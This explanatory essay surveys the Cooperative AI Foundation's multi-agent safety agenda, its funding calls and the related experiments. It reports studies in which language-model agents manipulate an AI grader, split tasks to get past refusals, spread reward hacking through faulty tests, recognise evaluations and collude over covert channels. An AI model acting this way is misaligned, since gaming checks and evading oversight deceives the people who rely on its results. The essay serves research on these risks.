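A simpler version of the earlier example, in which a buyer's private information prevented a sale, shows how much the two sides can lose. Suppose a seller with no costs faces a buyer who is equally likely to value the good at 4 or 10, and only the buyer knows which. Asking 10 earns the seller 5 on average, because half of buyers refuse, while asking 4 always earns 4. The seller therefore asks 10, and half the worthwhile trades fail. The average total gain is 5, and all of it goes to the seller.

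If buyers can prove how much they value the good, a buyer who values it at 4 does so and pays slightly less than 4. The seller infers that a buyer who offers no proof values it at 10, and asks 10. Every trade happens, and the average total gain rises to (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. Economists call this "unravelling", because one party's disclosure makes another's silence informative.

The ability to prove a value can also hurt some buyers. Suppose 30 per cent of buyers value the good at 10 and the rest value it at 4. The seller earns 3 on average by asking 10 and 4 by asking 4, so the seller asks 4, everyone trades, and a buyer who values the good at 10 gains 6. Once the other buyers can prove their lower value, the seller charges this buyer 10 and takes the gain of 6. The total gain stays the same, but some agents would have reason to resist a tool for disclosure. Hammond and colleagues point to a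 proposal by DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) to address this, in which an agent reveals private information only if guaranteed that doing so will not leave it worse off. Such schemes may suit software better than people, because other programs can read its code and cryptography can help verify what it discloses.

General progress in AI may not solve the problem. The seller in the example asks 10 because that is the profitable price, and a smarter seller would do the same. More capable agents may also find new ways to mislead. In a study the report describes, Shearer and colleagues (2023) trained an agent by reinforcement learning to maximise its profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark that other traders relied on.

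### When commitment helps and when it enables threats

The penalty contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma showed how commitment can help. AI systems may be able to make commitments that people can't. For instance, a system could commit to erasing a secret after using it, which a person can't do because people can't forget at will. It could also keep a promise with complicated conditions, covering cases that an ordinary contract leaves open.

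Hammond and colleagues warn that the ability to make credible commitments also helps extortionists, and give ransomware as an example. Suppose an attacker locks data worth 100 to its owner and demands 40. If the owner sees only a 30 per cent chance that paying will get the data back, the expected return on paying 40 is only 30, so the owner refuses. If the attacker can bind itself to restore the data, the owner gains 60 by paying. A rule that allowed agents to commit to promises but not to threats would not stop this extortion, because the attacker profits from a credible promise.

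Commitments can also be too rigid. A threat to retaliate deters best when nobody can call it off, which gives those who rely on it a reason to remove human control. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated, and there would have been little chance to stop it once it was triggered. Keeping a person involved may not be enough to prevent mistakes. During the Iraq war in 2003, a US missile defence system operating automatically shot down a British aircraft, killing two people. The operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

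Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting where agents may make commitments and designing agents that can renegotiate them. They also favour agent infrastructure, meaning shared systems outside the agents, such as unique identifiers that would let agents build reputations. They think reputation may favour cooperation over coercion, because an agent could build a reputation for carrying out threats only by accepting the losses from doing so and then escaping punishment.

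### Did the report shape the 2025 call?

The published version of the report can't be the source of the foundation's 2025 research areas, though its risk factors closely resemble them. Tilli's post on the Cooperative AI Foundation's website announcing the call is dated 6 December 2024, and the report came out on 19 February 2025.

A draft could still have influenced the call. The foundation's researchers organised the report after discussions in 2023 with members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, and they presented earlier versions at several events, including a workshop at NeurIPS that year. According to the acknowledgements, Tilli, who announced the call, commented on drafts, though perhaps not before December. Neither the announcement nor the report mentions joint drafting. The report cites the foundation's funding as an example of how to support research on multi-agent risks.

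The wording of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency* area provides further evidence. Researchers could propose to scale up information design, in which someone chooses what to reveal to influence how others act. They could also work on agents that reveal and verify private information conditionally, or on coordination after only a few interactions. These are three of the four research directions in the report's section on information asymmetries, in the same order. The foundation may have edited the web page after the report appeared, which would make the match weaker evidence.

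| 2025 area | Closest part of the report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (high priority) | Selection pressures |
| Propensities (high priority) | Selection pressures |
| Incentives among self-interested agents | Conflict, commitment and trust |
| AI that helps people cooperate | None |
| Networks and emergent properties | Network effects, destabilising dynamics, emergent agency |
| Information asymmetries and transparency | Information asymmetries, commitment and trust |
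| Collusion | Collusion |
| Multi-agent security | Multi-agent security |

Seven of the eight areas have a counterpart in the report, while only four had one among the 2020 paper's groups of capabilities. The two high-priority areas match less obviously than the others because neither is a risk factor. But Hammond and colleagues write that the most important research direction on selection pressures may be to learn how training affects "cooperation-relevant capabilities and dispositions", and the Cooperative AI Foundation used nearly the same phrase to name both areas. The wording is probably similar because the same small group worked on both documents at once, though this is an inference.

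The research area on AI that helps people cooperate goes back to the 2020 paper, and the 2025 report leaves out almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems. Miscoordination has no area of its own, which fits the call's focus on mixed-motive settings. The Cooperative AI Foundation believes the most important failures occur when agents have different objectives.

### Experiments on language-model agents

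Hammond and colleagues ran their own experiments where they could find no historical example or existing result. In one, two AI drivers had to make way for an ambulance. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. A vision model described each road scene to both copies, and each then chose a move. The pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations. Two copies without this training blocked it in 2 of 40.

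The high failure rate is unsurprising, since the researchers had trained the two models to follow incompatible rules. A pair trained on the same country's rules would have been a better comparison, because it would have separated the effect of the conflicting rules from that of the training. The experiment does show that two agents can fail together even when each follows a sensible convention.

Another experiment tested whether a model would attack an AI system grading it. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents, such as news articles and emails, which mentioned that certain phrases can manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score on a scale from 0 to 10. When they told the model that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in about 4 per cent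 of cases and obtained scores of 1,000. When they asked for the lowest possible score, it adapted the trick and obtained −1,000. It never tried this when told that a human would score the reviews. Further training by reinforcement learning, with rewards from the flawed scorer, quickly made the attempts more common.

Nobody had told the model to cheat, but the documents described how to. The result is evidence that a model can learn an attack from its training data and use it selectively, though it does not show that a model would invent one.

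The report also describes GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which language models share a resource, such as fish in a lake, that collapses if they take too much. Of 15 models, even the best kept the resource going in only 54 per cent of cases. When one agent began to take too much, others often responded by taking more themselves. Piatti and colleagues found that having the agents consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did partly remedied the problem.

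### Tilli's case against more game tests

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and later work has cast doubt on what such tests can show about any model. Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, published in November 2025, that another round of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments is unlikely to help. She lists GovSim among the examples of the usual approach. The foundation itself had paid for contests that tested agents in simulated social situations.

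She argues that results from a very simple game may not carry over to real life, while in a complex game it is hard to tell whether an agent was uncooperative or just reasoned badly. Language models also respond to how a researcher words a game, even when the payoffs stay the same. The classic games probably also appear in their training data, and the models may repeat what was written there.

A cooperative result can also be falsely reassuring. An agent that chose at random in the Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate half the time, and would look safer than a competent selfish agent that always defected. Tilli writes that the language-model agents of the time were not very strategic, so their cooperation might reveal little about their intentions. She expects agents to become more strategic, which would weaken this objection. Her last objection is that models may behave differently when they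 recognise an evaluation, and this should become a bigger problem as models improve. Several studies, including one by Needham and colleagues (2025), found that models can often recognise evaluations.

Tilli proposes to study the properties that produce cooperation, one at a time. Researchers would test how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and separately measure how strongly a given agent has it. One example is the temporal discount factor, which describes how much an agent values later rewards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, where a defection ends cooperation for good, cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting if the agent values a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now. With a discount factor of 0.4, permanent cooperation is worth 3 / 0.6 = 5 and defecting is worth 5 + 0.4 / 0.6, or about 5.67. With a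 factor of 0.6, cooperation is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. A researcher who had measured the agent's patience in unrelated tasks could predict its choice without showing it the game.

Tilli lists 27 properties from a workshop at the foundation's summer retreat in 2025. She groups them under basic motives, modelling oneself and others, communication and commitments, norms, and strategy. The properties include spite, keeping promises at a cost, skill at coercion, willingness to punish those who break norms, and how easily others can exploit the agent. She does not say which are desirable, since that depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use it. Some properties need finer definitions. For example, an agent that follows a norm only to avoid punishment may look the same in a test as one that would follow it anyway, but the two would behave differently when unobserved.

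Tilli's distinction between capabilities and propensities matches the high priorities that the foundation had announced eleven months earlier. Her post therefore cannot have been their source, but it argues for them more fully. The foundation has continued in this direction, scheduling a seminar for November 2026 on agents' capabilities to persuade, deceive and coerce each other, all three of which are on Tilli's list.

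### Properties that appear only in interaction

Testing agents one at a time could miss problems that arise only when they interact. Each of the driving models followed its own country's rules and would have passed an individual test of norm-following, but the failure appeared only when they were put together. The report describes a similar result by Jones and colleagues (2024), who combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that does not. They gave each model the parts of a task that it could do and would not refuse. Single models produced the vulnerable code the researchers wanted less than 3 per cent of the time, while the combination produced it 43 per cent of the time.

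These cases are less damaging to Tilli's proposal than they first appear. Anyone who knew both driving conventions could have predicted the blocked ambulance. The second result also follows from facts about each model, once someone notices that the task can be split. Both show that researchers must study combinations of properties, and Tilli's plan allows for this.

A harder case would be a group whose behaviour nobody could predict even from full knowledge of its members. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) cites a definition by the philosopher Ted Honderich under which emergent properties are unpredictable in this way. If AI agents develop dangerous properties of this kind, no list of individual traits will reveal them in advance. The concern is largely theoretical so far. Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced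 AI agents, and emergent agency is the only one of their risk factors without its own case study.

The number of combinations is a more immediate problem. Even if each of the 27 properties were either present or absent, a single agent could have any of about 134 million profiles, before accounting for the other agents it might meet. Researchers would need a theory of which combinations matter. Tilli also concedes that leaving out or misdefining an important property might make earlier results obsolete. She would therefore keep using simulations to check researchers' predictions of how agents with known properties will behave together.

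Her 2026 workshop paper, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, goes further towards meeting the objection. It adds "interactive properties that only manifest in relation to other agents" to those that researchers can observe in isolation. The foundation now supports both kinds of work. Its 2026 research area *The Science of Agent Networks* cites Tilli's paper on how individual properties shape a whole system, and also invites research on collective capabilities that nobody could predict from single agents. The foundation's *New Memo* (2026), which draws on a workshop held with the Brookings Institution, also recommends testing how agents behave when interacting with other systems.

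## The 2026 joint call on large populations of agents

On 11 June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of large populations of AI agents. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds science, manages the call. The other partners are Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. The funders ask for work on multi-principal systems, in which interacting agents act for different people or organisations, in the text of the call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Most teams of agents still work for a single principal, but the funders expect this to change.

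The first tier offers up to $300,000 for exploratory projects, and the second offers $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious or collaborative ones. Projects last one or two years. Companies may take part but can't lead, and the funders favour problems that commercial interests are unlikely to solve. Applications closed in early August. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* gives autumn 2026 as the expected date for announcing awards, but none of the funders appears to have announced any by early December.

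The call is more open about its sources than the 2025 research areas were. It names three works as its inspiration: the foundation's own report on multi-agent risks, a paper from Google DeepMind and a programme thesis from ARIA. It also lists 13 earlier works that these three build on, including the 2020 paper and the agendas by Clifton and by Conitzer and Oesterheld, but mostly doesn't explain what each contributed.

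### A general intelligence made of many agents

In the DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" of less general agents with complementary skills. AGI here means AI that can perform any task that humans routinely perform. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report and has a second find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them with code. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single system, which its developer can test before release.

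The paper's main reason for expecting this is cost. A business won't pay for the most powerful model if a cheap specialist does the job, so a market of specialists may develop. The paper also says individual agents can't complete long tasks, with most models limited to software tasks of under three hours. That claim is out of date, since current models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but the cost argument doesn't depend on it.

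A patchwork AGI might emerge at no clear moment, and people might not notice it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking which tasks groups of agents can do that single agents can't, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They propose four layers of defence: the design of the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and external regulation.

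Market design is the most developed layer. Agents would trade in an environment with controlled links to the outside world, and an agent might have to deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes task. This scheme depends heavily on how often cheating is detected. If an agent could gain 20 by cheating and an overseer would catch it a quarter of the time, a bond above 80 makes cheating unprofitable, because the expected loss exceeds 20. If the overseer catches only one cheat in 20, the bond has to exceed 400, which some honest operators could not afford.

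The authors acknowledge other weaknesses in the proposal. A market is valuable only if its agents can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so is also a possible route for harm. Some central body must run the registry and enforce the rules, and powerful people or the agents themselves might capture it. Many of the measures don't yet exist in practice.

### Contracts without intermediaries

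ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) starts from transaction costs, the effort of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements. ARIA wants agents to make contracts securely, at scale and without intermediaries, using cryptography and secure hardware. A delivery vehicle's agent could pay residents' agents a small fee for driving down their street, a deal too small to be worth negotiating today. A lender's agent could prove it had deleted a customer's financial history after making a decision.

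ARIA treats this as a separate problem from making agents capable or aligned, and believes progress is possible even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. The thesis cites Conitzer and Oesterheld and thanks Lewis Hammond, which documents its connection with cooperative AI. However, ARIA dropped game theory as a core research topic between the thesis's first version, in November 2025, and its second, in February 2026.

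Tomašev and colleagues want a central directory that ties every agent to a legal owner, while ARIA wants agents to deal with each other directly, without a platform that can see everything. ARIA also lists hidden communication among the new things that agents can do, though it recognises that agents might use cryptography to collude against people. The joint call treats covert channels as a dangerous capability. Cryptography may resolve part of this conflict, because it can let an agent prove that it has an accountable owner without revealing who the owner is.

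### Testbeds and the science of agent networks

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes the lack of realistic, reproducible test environments as the first major bottleneck. The funders want researchers to be able to study, over long periods, populations of the most advanced agents with tools, memory, budgets and ways to communicate. Examples include virtual marketplaces and workflows that span several organisations. A testbed should also be secure enough for studying dangerous behaviour, and its designers should be able to explain when its results apply to real deployments.

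Simulations are hard to make both realistic and large. If running one advanced agent costs $2 an hour, running 1,000 of them for a week costs $336,000, more than a first-tier grant. One option is to train smaller models to imitate the advanced ones, but researchers then have to show that the smaller models imitate the behaviour under study accurately. The funders invite work on this trade-off and on using data from real deployments to check simulations.

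The second area, the science of agent networks, covers how a population's behaviour depends on its members and their connections. Researchers could study how attacks and failures spread, or whether a population changes abruptly at some threshold. Suppose each agent that picks up a fault passes it on to 0.9 others on average. A single fault then reaches about 10 agents, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² and so on adds up to 10. If a small change in how agents connect raises the average to 1.1, the fault may spread through much of the population.

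The funders also want a usable definition of collective agency, since some existing ones require more observations and experiments than anyone could carry out. They would also support tests of whether groups can resist being shut down or accumulate resources in ways that their members can't. The foundation's influence shows in its reference list for this area, which has seven works, three co-written by Hammond and a fourth written by Tilli.

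### Do agents behave differently in company?

The call assumes that studying agents one at a time is not enough. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested a version of this assumption in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Most ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

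When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and no submission was labelled as having passed. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread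 of cheating depends on the task.

Being in a large group made no difference by itself. Only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty. In an earlier experiment, a third of team members had cheated before seeing anyone else's work, but Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

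Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of misbehaviour, which is true if the agent sees nobody else's work. But an evaluator could find the problem by showing one agent a record that contains a successful cheat, as Vaid did in many of the experiments. The agent's own propensities matter too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This fits Tilli's proposal to measure individual properties and use them to predict group behaviour. Vaid's agents worked under shared instructions, so the experiments don't show what happens when agents act for different principals.

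### Commitment as agent infrastructure

The third area is agent infrastructure. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Strengthening Agent Infrastructure* notes that protocols such as Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents, are spreading quickly and tend to put usefulness before security. Once many developers depend on a protocol, it is hard to replace, so the funders want researchers to test and strengthen existing systems instead of designing competing ones.

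Identity and reputation systems made for people may not work for agents, because agents can be copied. If an owner makes 1,000 copies of an agent and they all share one reputation, a fraud by one copy would harm the other 999. If each copy starts with a new reputation, the owner can escape a bad record by making another copy. Researchers could work on systems that handle copying, or on ways for agents to prove facts about themselves without revealing private data.

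The funders want infrastructure that lets agents make credible commitments without a third party to enforce them. Commitment was also one of the four groups of capabilities in the 2020 paper. An agent could, for example, delegate a decision to a simpler program whose code the other side can check. The funders cite Moshe Tennenholtz's "Program Equilibrium" (2004), which considers players who submit programs that can read each other's code.

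In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, suppose A and B submit the same program, which cooperates if the other side's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and each gets 3. If B switches to any other program, A's program defects, and B gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither side can gain by switching, so they can sustain cooperation without a court, a penalty or a second round.

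The rule is fragile, because one extra space in B's code would make the programs different and lead both to defect. Oesterheld's program, which usually simulates its opponent and copies the result, avoids this problem. Both approaches require proof that the displayed program is the one that will run, which secure hardware might provide. Programs can also make threats credible as easily as promises. The funders therefore ask for defences against malicious delegates and for commitments that owners can verifiably revoke.

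The fourth area, oversight and control, concerns keeping populations of agents safe once people have deployed them.

### Which mechanisms work for language models

Theory shows that agents can cooperate with the right infrastructure, but not whether real agents will. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four mechanisms using the same models and games. Emanuel Tewolde holds one of the foundation's PhD fellowships, and Conitzer, whose laboratory the foundation helped to set up, is one of the paper's two senior authors.

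*Repetition* lets the same players meet again. *Reputation* gives players new partners but shows them how those partners behaved in the past. *Mediation* lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public. For example, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With the payoffs above, two players who delegate get 3 each, while a player who refuses when the other delegates gets at most 1. Tennenholtz's programs work the same way, but with readable code instead of a trusted mediator. *Contracting* lets players agree on payments that depend on their actions. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

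Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, although universal defection also remains stable. They then tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two, in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told the models to maximise their own points and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

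| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' own and others' histories | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with partners' own history only | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the newer models nearly always defected, and selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracting, selection favoured cooperation. This is encouraging if users will switch to whichever agent earns them most.

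The averages hide unequal results across models. Under contracting, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557 and GPT-4o scored 0.450. Contracts move payoffs between players, so a model that accepts poor terms can lose even when the group does well.

The poor result for reputation matters because the joint call lists reputation among the systems to strengthen. More information made results worse, and models were less cooperative towards partners who had just cooperated than towards partners with no history. Tewolde's explanation in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* is that contracts state the new incentives openly, whereas a history has to be interpreted. The agents also had no way to agree on what counted as good behaviour. A version with explicit norms might do better, so the ranking applies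 only to these designs and to models that are now several generations old.

Tewolde also describes a later study of whether agents cooperate more with others who tend to make similar decisions. The agents did, but the effect was much the same when the similarity score was random, so an attacker could exploit it by faking a high score.

### What the call leaves out

The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of exclusions rules out several kinds of work that the 2025 call had invited or allowed.

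| Topic | 2025 call | 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| AI that helps people cooperate | A research area of its own | Excluded |
| General cooperative capabilities | High priority for defining, measuring and explaining them | Work to increase them excluded without a clear safety motivation |
| Cooperation by individual agents | Propensities a high priority | Training methods excluded if tests stop at one agent or a pair |
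| Simple games | Allowed if the results would apply to advanced agents | Excluded without a concrete way to extend the results to realistic populations |

The first row shows the clearest reversal. The second is a smaller reversal than it seems, because the 2025 area was about understanding capabilities, and the 2026 call still funds research on how those capabilities affect whole systems. But the foundation's mission is to raise cooperative intelligence, and a proposal to do only that would now be rejected. The last exclusion would also apply to *CoopEval* in its present form, although Tewolde plans to extend the comparison to richer settings.

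These exclusions may mean that the foundation's priorities have changed, or only that five funders chose the part of the field they all wanted to support. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that some excluded topics "are being pursued through other channels", but doesn't specify which topics or channels. ARIA did have its own channel, the *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), which had opened four months earlier as part of a programme worth nearly £50 million.

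The foundation has also continued to organise events on AI that helps people cooperate. According to its list of posts, it published insights from its October 2025 retreat on the subject and held a seminar on AI and deliberative democracy that November. On 5 July 2026, less than a month after the joint call opened, it co-hosted a workshop in Seoul on AI for democracy. Its *Supercooperation* recap describes Team Mirai, a Japanese party that uses AI to turn citizens' complaints into draft policies, and a system that sends AI agents into online debates to argue for their users. When participants voted on 33 statements, they agreed most widely with a prediction that political incentives will defeat most of today's AI tools for cooperation. The recap includes an invitation for people who need funding for such work to get in touch.

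The workshop is good evidence that the foundation hasn't lost interest in human cooperation, but weaker evidence about its grants, because a workshop costs far less than a research programme. The only open call that the foundation runs alone appears to be the *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, which closes on 20 December 2026. Its scope is broad enough to include AI that helps people cooperate, but it pays only $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, with no tuition or living stipend. A division of labour explains the joint call's exclusions better than a loss of interest does, but a team that wants a large grant to build AI for human negotiation currently has no open call from the foundation to apply to.
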